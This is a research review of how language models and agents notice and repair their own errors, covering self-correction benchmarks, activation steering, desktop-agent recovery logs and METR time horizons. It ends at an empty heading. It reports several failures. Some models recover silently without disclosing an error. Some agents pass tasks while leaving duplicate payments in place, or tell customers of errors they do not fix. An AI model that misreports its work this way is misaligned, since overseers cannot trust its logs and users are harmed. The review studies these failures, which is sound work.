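*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measures how often a model reaches the right answer after being given a wrong one. For example, the question might be "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer "The answer is 3." In one version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui writes the wrong answer into the model's reply and lets the model continue. The wrong answer is worded identically in both versions.

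A model that corrects the user's error but not its own evidently knows enough to make the correction. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On school maths, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was the user's and 65.5% of the time when it was the model's. Its blind spot score was therefore 1 − 0.655 ÷ 0.974 = 0.328, meaning it missed about a third of the corrections it could make. A model that never corrected its own text would score 1, and one that corrected its own text more often than the user's would score below zero.

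Tsui tested 14 models without reasoning training on three sets of problems. The first set contained trivial questions. In the second, GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake into solutions to school maths problems, and the third used mistakes that language models had really made in harder mathematics. The average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer on average:

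| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's text | The same, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School maths | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder maths | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word doesn't indicate what is wrong or where, so the models must already have been able to find and fix most of these errors. But it does suggest that something is wrong, which is true of every answer in the benchmark. A model that doubted everything would therefore do well on this benchmark, but it would do badly in ordinary use, where Huang and colleagues found that doubt makes models lose more right answers than they gain. Tsui's tests don't measure how many right answers models would change to wrong ones after "Wait".

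The comparison also changes more than who appears to have made the error. A model that has just written "The answer is 3" has finished its reply and may stop, but a model that receives the same words from a user has to write something. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the words from the effect of whose turn it is. A real agent may have the same difficulty as the model that has finished its reply, because nothing obvious prompts it to recheck a step that looks finished.

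Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some were slightly better at correcting their own errors than the user's. The clearest comparison comes from models whose reasoning can be turned on or off. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-14B corrected 12% of errors in its own text with reasoning off and 84% with it on. With reasoning off and "Wait" added, it corrected 87%. Tsui attributes the difference to training examples, which ordinarily rarely show anyone making and correcting a mistake.

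### Does the blind spot carry over between tasks?

Tsui also tested four of the ordinary models on two kinds of puzzle outside mathematics. In one, the model had to work out an order from a set of clues, and in the other it had to keep track of objects that people were swapping. The blind spot averaged 62.8%, close to the figure for mathematics, but it was about 78% for tracking objects and 48% for working out an order. The weakness therefore appears in several kinds of task, though its size in one does not reliably predict its size in another.

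If one tendency to check explains all the results, the models that correct themselves best on one set should also do so on the others. Tsui reports moderate positive correlations between the blind spots on the three main sets. The 14 models' published accuracies at correcting errors in their own text are also positively correlated, at 0.72 between trivial questions and school maths, 0.56 between school and harder maths, and 0.49 between trivial questions and harder maths.

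With only 14 models, seven of them from the same Qwen family, the last of these correlations could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.06 to 0.81. General capability probably explains some of the correlation too, as it does for other benchmarks. The three sets are also similar to each other, and a correlation between two sets of maths problems can't show whether a model that catches its arithmetic slips would notice 600 missing customer records.

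### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors usually contradict information the model has, while its own errors are more likely to come from missing information, which rechecking won't supply.

Tsui's check on natural errors suggests that models correct far fewer of these than of planted errors. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected on mathematics and factual questions, then showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors. For planted errors in a user's message, the averages were 62% to 91%. Excluding olympiad-level problems from one of the sources raised its figures only to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

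The models had the knowledge to catch the natural errors they did correct, but had missed them at first. They may have been able to correct others too, so Tsui treats the percentages as a lower limit. Tsui describes the size of the blind spot as a property of the controlled design, and doesn't claim that 64.5% is the share of real mistakes that a reminder to check would fix. The percentages for natural errors make that interpretation hard to support.

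Reasoning models show a similar contrast. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's working and let it continue. They tested three models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The error usually carried through the rest of the working to a wrong conclusion, yet on school maths the final answer was right in 55% to 78% of cases. The models corrected the error in their working in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small model from another family, did so in 43% of cases on school maths and 82% on harder maths.

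Phan and colleagues found the same silent recoveries on newly written problems, which makes it less likely that the models had seen the public problems in training and remembered the answers. The recoveries also occurred when the researchers hid the question and left the model only the faulty working, so it is less likely that the models were ignoring the working and solving the problem again.

Silent recovery was much rarer on the original problems, which had no planted errors. When a model's working reached a wrong conclusion on these problems, its final answer was right at most 11% of the time, according to the published figures. Planting errors is therefore a good way to test whether a model checks work it could correct, but it doesn't reliably show how often the model will recover from its own mistakes.

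### Fixing an error without mentioning it

A model that recovers silently gets the answer right but leaves the error uncorrected in the transcript. Chen, Su and colleagues studied when models will say that an earlier claim was wrong in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026). They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's thoughts during a task and kept only the tasks in which the model carried on without correcting it. Then they asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some runs they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in the system's memory. They counted a correction only if the model identified the claim and rejected it.

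In ten of the 12 combinations of model and task tested, at least one of the new labels produced a statistically significant increase in the rate at which the model rejected false claims. The largest increase in each of the ten ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 17% of the false claims when it audited its own thoughts and 70% when the claims appeared as memory entries. Repeating the claim inside the model's thoughts raised the rate only to 23%, so repetition alone wasn't enough to produce the larger increase. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%.

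The labels had little effect on final answers. When Llama 3.3 70B audited its own thoughts on mathematics, it rejected none of the false claims but still gave the right answer in 70% of tasks. When the claims came from memory, it rejected 87% of them and gave the right answer in 57% of tasks, a drop that could be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether models report errors than about whether they recover from them. Someone overseeing an agent would want it to do both, because if its log contains a false claim and a correct result, the overseer can't tell whether the agent noticed the error or was lucky.

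Each combination had only 30 tasks, all chosen because the model had already failed to correct itself. Taking the best of four labels for each model also makes the gains look larger than any single label would produce. Some reasoning models don't need the help. DeepSeek-R1 rejected every false claim under every label, though with only 10 to 13 tasks per label, but Qwen3-30B, another reasoning model, still improved by 30 points.

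The effect appeared in both arithmetic and logic puzzles, which suggests that noticing errors in the two relies on something shared. But the memory label usually worked best in arithmetic, while a plain user message worked best in the newly written logic puzzles. Chen and colleagues suspect that models reject a claim most readily when it comes from the kind of source that would normally make it.

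### Detecting, locating and correcting

The experiments so far score the end of the process, either a right answer or an open rejection of the error. Li tried to measure the stages separately, using models' own errors on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. The main results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Share detected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 30 | 57% | 17% |
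| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 148 | 10% | 29% |

Li's data can't support the paper's headline paradox, that the most accurate model corrects the smallest share of its errors. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three models, corrected five of its 30 errors, and three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-Chat's correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which contains all of GPT-3.5's interval. All three models are also several generations old.

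Li's explanation, that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes, could still be right. When the models classified their own errors, GPT-3.5 attributed 62% of its errors to calculation, while DeepSeek-Chat attributed 77% of its errors to misreading the problem or faulty logic. But the models may be bad at classifying their own errors.

GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, a gap far too large to be chance, yet they corrected similar shares. Li concludes that detection and correction are largely independent. A simpler explanation may be that GPT-3.5 was more inclined to call solutions wrong. Li measured detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. In people, this tendency would count as a bias in confidence, not as skill at telling right answers from wrong ones. To separate the two, Li would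 have needed to include correct solutions and count false alarms.

A model can also pass the correction test without detecting its error, because it may get the problem right on a second attempt. Repeating the process for up to three rounds raised Claude 3 Haiku's correction rate to 61%. The test included only problems that the model had already got wrong, so there were no initially correct answers that extra attempts could change to wrong ones.

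Localisation is the weakest part of the study. Li asked the models to name the faulty step, then gave each model its own answer as a hint. With the hint, the correction rate fell to 15% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for Claude 3 Haiku, but rose to 27% for DeepSeek-Chat. Li didn't check whether the models had named the right step, so the hints may have been wrong. A 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues gives better evidence that finding an error and fixing it can be separate abilities. According to Chen and colleagues, it found that models could fix an error once they knew where it was, but couldn't find it themselves.

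### Why some tasks gain more from correction

If models have separate capacities for different domains, self-correction might help more in some tasks than in others. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven benchmarks. Some methods had the model criticise its own answer, and others let it consult tools such as a search engine. The gains ranged from about 13 points on hard science questions to almost nothing on common-sense ones.

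Their averages mostly leave out one method, a version of a technique called Reflexion without its tools, which lowered accuracy on five of the six benchmarks where they tried it. Including it reduces most of the gains by two or three points. The third column below does so. The last column applies the formula from Huang and colleagues' experiment and assumes that models fix 15% of their wrong answers and spoil 3% of their right ones on every benchmark:

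| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Average change, in points | Change with equal skill everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 19% | +11.0 | +11.7 |
| Algebra word problems (AQUA) | 61% | +4.4 | +4.0 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 75% | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 73% | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| Multi-step factual questions (HotpotQA) | 81% | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86% | −1.1 | −0.6 |
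| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 80% | −1.8 | +0.6 |

The fit is close, but the two rates were chosen to produce it. A model that was equally good at correcting itself in every domain would still gain most where it started worst, because it would have more errors to fix and fewer right answers to lose. Unequal gains on these benchmarks are therefore not evidence of separate capacities, but they aren't evidence of a single one either, because averages over many models and methods could hide large differences between domains.

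The science result also calls for some caution because the models' starting accuracy was 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options. This suggests that something other than poor reasoning lowered their scores. If they sometimes failed to give an answer in a form that could be scored, a second attempt would help whether or not they had noticed an error.

Question format also affects how models correct themselves. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions with and without answer options and asked them to revise their answers up to five times. With options, the models rarely changed their answers, so they kept the right ones but also most of the wrong ones. Without options, they changed their answers more often, which helped in the first round or two but did more harm later. Two benchmarks on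 the same subject can therefore show different patterns of correction because only one is multiple choice.

### Probes and steering

As a language model reads or writes each word, it computes thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers use probes to look for signs of error in these numbers, and steering to change the numbers and see how the model's behaviour changes. They usually steer by recording the model's average activations in two situations, subtracting one average from the other, and adding a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model is working. They call this difference a direction, or a steering vector.

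Tsui calculated how a model's activations differed when the same error was in the user's message instead of the model's own text. Shifting the activations towards those for the user's message made models correct more of the errors in their own text. In Llama 3.1 8B, a moderate shift raised the correction rate on school maths from 2% to 26%, compared with 65% when the error was in the user's message. A random shift of the same size had no effect.

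Tsui used this conversational-role direction, taken from school maths, to raise the correction rate from 2% to 13% on harder maths and from 14% to 49% on trivial questions. The effects in Qwen2.5-7B were smaller, and on trivial questions they were indistinguishable from those of a random change. So the direction is partly shared across tasks, but the evidence comes from two small models and mostly from arithmetic.

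"Wait" seems to work differently. It greatly increased correction, but Tsui found that it barely moved the models' activations along the conversational-role direction. Tsui therefore divides self-correction into three parts: knowing how to fix an error, treating one's own text as something to correct, and starting a recheck. If that is right, improving any one part could help in many domains, but no single capacity would underlie all three.

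*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction linked to backtracking, which is when a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. The researchers calculated this direction from the activations of a base model, before any reasoning training. Adding it made the reasoning version of the same model backtrack but didn't have that effect on the base model. Reasoning training had apparently connected an existing signal to a new behaviour, which would help explain how modest training could produce a good deal of self-correction at once. The result doesn't show that the signal means "this is wrong", because a model can also backtrack from sound reasoning.

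### Why error detectors travel badly

Probes trained to detect errors give a less unified picture. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports that probes could detect a model's errors from its activations, and that a probe trained on one dataset did better than chance on others. After comparing the probes with a simpler method based on the probabilities the model gives to its words, the researchers concluded that a universal signal of truth didn't explain the success on other datasets. They proposed that models have many separate signals, each tied to a particular skill.

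Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025, *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*) tested such probes on more realistic true and false statements, including some the models had written. They confirmed only part of the earlier findings in the two models they studied, and the probes still had difficulty with model-generated text, which is the kind an agent would need to check. Kumaran and colleagues' result is more encouraging. They found a signal for wrong answers that carried over between two tasks, which shows that some transfer is possible.

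Steering transferred better than error detectors partly because its test was easier. Tsui took a steering direction from one set of maths problems and applied it to another, whereas the detector studies moved probes between datasets that required different skills. Detectors might also transfer well between two sets of maths problems. Phan and colleagues trained probes on school maths to distinguish runs with a planted error from clean ones, and the probes worked almost perfectly on harder maths. But a planted error leaves faulty working behind, which is probably much easier to recognise than a natural mistake.

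A simple probe may find no signal for a behaviour even when researchers can reliably change that behaviour. Chen and colleagues looked for such a signal in Qwen2.5-72B, which had rejected false claims at very different rates depending on the label. Their probe was right 57% of the time when predicting whether the model would reject a claim, no better than always guessing the more common outcome. They used only the final layer and 150 examples, so the signal could easily be somewhere else.

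The best test of a shared signal so far applies a signal from arithmetic to logic problems. Phan and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations in clean runs from those in runs where it had silently recovered from a planted error. The words most strongly associated with the resulting "critique vector" included "Wait", "Nope" and "however". Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on school maths problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%.

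They then asked the models to find the faulty step in solutions from other sources. The same vector improved detection by about five points in difficult mathematics and, in Qwen3-4B, from 52% to 56% on a mixed set of reasoning problems. It also made Qwen3-4B raise more false alarms on correct solutions, so part of the effect was a greater tendency to report errors. The combined score still improved, so the vector did more than increase that tendency, but the benefit outside mathematics was small.

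## What agents do after their own mistakes

In logs of agents working on computer desktops, where nobody planted the errors, agents repair about half of their mistakes without help, usually within a few steps. After repairing one error, they repair later errors of the same type far more often than errors of other types. This looks like learning specific to that type of error, but the pattern could arise without any learning. Other benchmarks from 2026 suggest that the point where recovery fails depends on the error, the model and how clearly the environment shows that something is wrong.

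### Finding 1,403 errors in agents' logs

*When to Intervene?* (October 2026) follows individual errors from start to finish. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 runs and 1,403 errors from two public collections of logs. In 986 of the runs, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 used a mouse and keyboard for desktop tasks such as editing spreadsheets. In the other 273, an agent built on GPT-5 did tasks on websites.

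Two newer language models separately marked the errors in each log. Three researchers checked every label, and where the models disagreed, they reread the whole log and settled the labels together. For each error, they recorded the step where it began, the step where the agent showed that it had noticed, and the step where the problem was gone. They also specified what evidence in the log would count as a repair. A repair could count even if the agent did not finish the task.

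In one log, an agent is searching for a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it selects the browser's address bar instead of the box for the departure airport, and at step 4 it types "SEA", the code for Seattle, there. It notices the mistake at step 5 but doesn't reopen Delta's site and resume the search until step 8.

Agents repaired 725 errors but visibly noticed only 553 of them. The other 172 went away as the agent carried on with the task. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages after learning that one product is too expensive and the other meets every requirement. If it then selects the right product, it has escaped the loop without showing that it noticed the loop.

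### How often agents recover

Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The gap could come from the tasks, but also from the model, the interface or the records. GPT-5 did all of the web tasks and none of the desktop ones, and it worked through different software from the desktop agents. The web logs have no screenshots, so the researchers had to rely on text records and may have missed some repairs.

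| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 49 |

The recovery rate doesn't reflect how many errors an agent avoids. Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it left slightly fewer unrepaired because it made fewer errors.

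The three desktop agents attempted largely the same tasks. On tasks where all three made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.8%. The newer Claude model recovered more often than the older one, though the two did not make the same errors.

The models also differed in which tasks they fully recovered on. Among the shared tasks where at least one model repaired all of its errors, all three did so on 7.8%, and only one did so on 52.9%. Chance could easily produce so little overlap, so it may not count against a general capacity, even though a model that is good at recovering should recover on most tasks. Suppose each model fully recovers on 40% of tasks, independently of the others. Of the tasks where at least one model fully recovers, all three would do so on 0.4³ ÷ (1 − 0.6³), or 8%, and only one would on 55%. The percentages leave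 out tasks where no model fully recovered, and whether the real overlap is larger or smaller than chance would produce depends on how many of those there were.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, classified 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. In 12 of its failed runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in two. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. So a model can repeat failed actions less often and still be poor at judging whether a task is finished. The counts are small, and because a stronger model tends to fail on harder tasks, the two sets of failures aren't strictly comparable.

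### Does one repair help with the next?

ReInBench's most direct evidence on whether the capacity is general comes from what agents did after repairing an error. ReInBench paired each repaired error with every error that began later in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, such as typing into the wrong box a second time, but only 47.5% of those of a different type, such as a wrong file path.

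A natural explanation is that agents learn specific repairs, since a successful repair stays in the agent's record of the run and the agent can repeat it. If the first repair had made agents more careful in general, they should also have repaired errors of other types more often. But they repaired these errors 51.7% of the time, slightly less often than errors as a whole.

Differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all errors are wrong clicks, which agents repair 90% of the time, and half are misread instructions, which they repair 30% of the time. Nobody learns anything. Three quarters of the errors that agents repair will then be wrong clicks, so the repair rates for later errors will be

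same type: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%

other type: 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 45%

These figures almost exactly match those in the study. In this example, too, agents repair later errors of the other type less often than errors in general (45% versus 60%), so a low repair rate for other types does not rule out some general learning either.

Some errors seem easier to repair than others. A system built to predict whether an agent would repair an error was right 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. It was given up to five steps of the run, ending with the error. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 56% to 67% of the time.

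The speed of repairs gives somewhat better evidence of learning. The later repair took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of pairs where both errors were of the same type, and in 52.5% of other pairs. These figures include ties, which are probably common because at least half of desktop repairs take two steps or fewer. If 30% of pairs tied and agents got no faster, the later repair would take no more steps in 65% of pairs. So agents probably got faster at repairing repeated types of error, but there is no sign that they got faster at repairing other types.

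A better test would hold the type of error constant by comparing how often the same model repairs wrong clicks before and after it first repairs one. Comparing how often it repairs other types of error before and after that point would show whether the learning spreads.

### From noticing to repairing

When agents repaired an error in ReInBench, they usually noticed it about one step after it began. The time from noticing to repair varied more. In desktop tasks, agents made 73.3% of their successful repairs within two steps of noticing the error. Counting from when the error began, the median repair took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, while the longest took 78 and 48. These times cover only successful repairs, so they can't show whether agents missed the other errors or noticed them but couldn't fix them.

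Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, used hints to separate these possibilities. They took 619 failed runs on long desktop tasks and restored the computer to various points from the decisive error onwards. The model that had made the error then continued under three conditions: without help, with a notice that it had made an error, and with the error's location and type. For the three strongest models, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, recovery rose from 18% without help to 24% with the notice and 37% with the location and type. These rates are lower than those in ReInBench partly because every error came from a failed run, so the agent had already missed one chance to repair it, and partly because Hu and colleagues counted a recovery only if the agent finished the task.

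The help that worked depended on the type of error. When agents took over straight after the error, they recovered from 33 of 118 slips such as misclicks, and hints did not change that number. The notice mostly helped with misread screens. No agent recovered from a planning error unaided, but giving agents the error's location led to 23 further recoveries, 19 of them from planning errors. Even with the location, agents recovered from only two of about 145 errors in which they had stopped too early or got stuck in a loop.

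This looks like evidence that detection and localisation are separate abilities, but a single capacity could also explain it if planning errors are harder and so need bigger hints. Runs that spanned several programs separate localisation from correction more clearly. In these runs, agents went back to the program where the error began 33% of the time when unaided and 93% of the time when they knew the location. Only about one in ten of those that went back recovered, with or without the hint. Many of these agents were weak models that seldom finish such tasks even when nothing has gone wrong, so they may have struggled with the task as much as with the repair.

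*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of an agent noticing errors about equally often in two setups but recovering from them at different rates. Its benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, has 1,216 cases in which an agent takes over a desktop task after an error. GPT 5.1 recognised the error in 34% of cases alone and in 35% with Jedi-7B, a small model that helps it find the right place on the screen. But when it took over one step after the error, it finished 16.5% of the tasks alone and 44.2% with Jedi-7B. Jedi-7B would make any desktop task easier, so the gain isn't purely in recovery. Still, an agent may notice an error and choose a sensible response, then fail because it can't click on the right button.

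Which stage causes trouble also depends on the model. *SecondChance* gave 12 models similar hints and added a fourth condition with a repair plan. In customer service, 11 of them corrected no errors until they had the plan, even when told which action was wrong. The strongest model, GPT-6.1-sol, improved with each hint, correcting 24% of errors unaided, 29% when told there was an error, 37% when told where it was and 42% when given a plan.

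Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol was also the only model that usually admitted the error. It told the simulated customer in 74% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, the small model gpt-oss-20b told the customer in 61% of its runs but corrected nothing.

Hu and colleagues report one result that favours a single capacity. Their six models ranked in nearly the same order on recovery as on ordinary success on the same benchmark, with a correlation of 0.89. But the models' ordinary success ranged from 5% to 85%, so general capability may explain the match. *SecondChance* found a less consistent ranking across tasks. GPT-6.1-sol completed the most recoveries in customer service, while Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller model, completed the most in a set of tool-use tasks when both models had repair plans (24%, against 19% for GPT-6.1-sol).

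### Repairs and finished tasks

In ReInBench, 727 runs contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% of those where they repaired some, and 20.6% of those where they repaired none.

Partly repaired runs contain at least two errors, whereas many of the others may contain just one, so the partly repaired runs were probably harder to begin with. Their outcomes therefore don't show that partial repair is useless. Easy tasks may also explain some of the success after full repair, since they make both repairing errors and finishing more likely.

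The 20.6% shows that some errors don't stop an agent from passing, but passing doesn't always mean the agent fixed the error. In the part of *SecondChance* that simulates everyday apps, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including some where a duplicate payment remained. Of the benchmark's 129 errors, 15 could not be undone with the tools available, so even an agent with a perfect capacity for recovery would not have repaired them.

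### When the environment does the noticing

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs. Agents fixing bugs in software projects often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, while agents working through a computer's command line more often noticed their mistakes and stayed stuck. This is the opposite of what we would expect if noticing were the main obstacle to recovery. Overall, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake.

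Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software projects provide a lot of it. A failing test, for example, can lead an agent to rewrite a faulty function even if the agent never works out where it first went wrong. The definition of recovery may also explain part of the difference, because it includes any run that solved the task after a mistake. If mistakes in software projects are more often harmless, agents will more often be counted as recovering from mistakes they never noticed. Either way, an agent's success at recovering in one domain is weak evidence of how well it would do without the same feedback.

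When a fault comes from outside the agent, recovery can depend heavily on the agent's surroundings. Suppose an agent charges a customer for a subscription and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models on 12 simulated business tasks, with software that retried after any error. On tasks they could do without a fault, the models recovered in 78% of cases when the connection failed before the charge or other change went through, but in only 21% when it failed just afterwards.

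Sah and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on when a fault occurs and should not be treated as a single capability. Their results are better evidence about the systems than about the models, because the retry rule was part of the software. When they made every server recognise and ignore duplicate requests, the same two models recovered in 97% of cases.

### AI scientists that ignore their results

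In scientific work, an agent may get clear feedback and fail to act on it. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. In one domain, the agent must identify the metal ions in a solution by adding chemicals and watching for changes. If it suspects silver but the expected solid doesn't form, it should reconsider. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

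Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the reasoning in a sample of these runs, marking each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and change of belief. In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. This happened in 82% of runs on tasks that follow a set procedure (such as running a simulation), 66% of runs on planning how to make a molecule, and 60% of runs on tasks that require forming and testing hypotheses. Agents revised a belief after evidence contradicted it in only 26% of runs.

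Ríos-García and colleagues argue that agents reason in the same way whatever the task requires. If so, the weakness would be general, and fixing it might improve recovery in many fields. The figures are consistent with their claim but don't establish it. A long run counts toward the 68% even if the agent ignored only one result, and some results in a routine procedure need no response. The 26% is a share of all runs, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it doesn't measure how often agents respond to contradictions.

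The researchers began some runs with steps copied from an earlier successful run. In tasks that followed a set procedure, the first one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. In identifying ions, working out molecular structures and planning how to make molecules, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution, because with a shorter head start they still had to interpret each new result and decide what to do next.

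## How agents' success on long tasks varies by domain and over time

The length of the software tasks that AI agents can finish has grown at a fairly steady pace for years, at least for tasks with checkable answers. Agents do less well on work that needs judgement and on the jobs that AI researchers give them. Progress on a single very hard task can look abrupt even when average progress is smooth, because one model may fail every time and the next may succeed every time.

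### How METR measures the length of tasks

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how it works on 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a program to sort items into categories. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task in total, and METR averages the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI then tries the tasks several times, and a program scores the results regardless of how long the AI took.

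METR's original method fits a curve to each AI's successes and failures:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of finishing a task that takes a person time *t*, *α* reflects the AI's ability, and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%.

A model with a horizon of four hours and a *β* of 0.6 would be unreliable on four-hour tasks. It would finish about 65% of two-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. It would have at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of 48 minutes or less.

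The horizon is based only on task completion, so a model can lengthen it by repairing more of its errors, making fewer errors, or knowing more about software.

### The trend on checkable tasks

METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. They now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

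A doubling time that keeps shrinking means growth is faster than exponential, and better recovery from errors could help explain this. But the estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the larger set isn't an independent check on the smaller one, because they share 155 tasks.

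The horizons of the best models are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were long enough to challenge that model, and METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The new tasks from November are longer, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of their human times are estimates too.

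Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves, because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with different assumptions about human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to better engineers, whose times would make those tasks look too short. This could distort the doubling time as well.

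### Work without a checkable answer

METR's update also included tasks that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI for METR to use, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. Recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

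This gap could come from a weakness in noticing errors. A failing test can alert an agent to faulty code, but nothing similar flags a dull proposal, so the agent has to recognise the problem itself. The philosophy task fits this explanation fairly well, because the model only has to judge someone else's argument.

A proposal can contain no errors and still be useless, perhaps because METR already has a test that measures the same thing. Checking the proposal again won't give the model a better idea. A model that scores philosophical arguments differently from people may have different standards for a good argument, in which case it isn't overlooking anything by those standards.

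Training may also explain why success varies by domain. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. This is easier in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, than in choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to improve faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Reinforcement learning on code could make a model better at both writing code and spotting faults in it, so this explanation is compatible with models being weak at noticing errors in other domains.

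METR could separate these possibilities by giving hints, as Hu and colleagues did with desktop agents. It could return each rejected test first with only a notice that it isn't good enough, and then with the staff's reasons. Noticing was probably the main problem if the notice alone led to useful tests, and wasn't the main problem if even the reasons didn't help. The present results can't settle this, and there are too few of these tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

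### Horizons outside software

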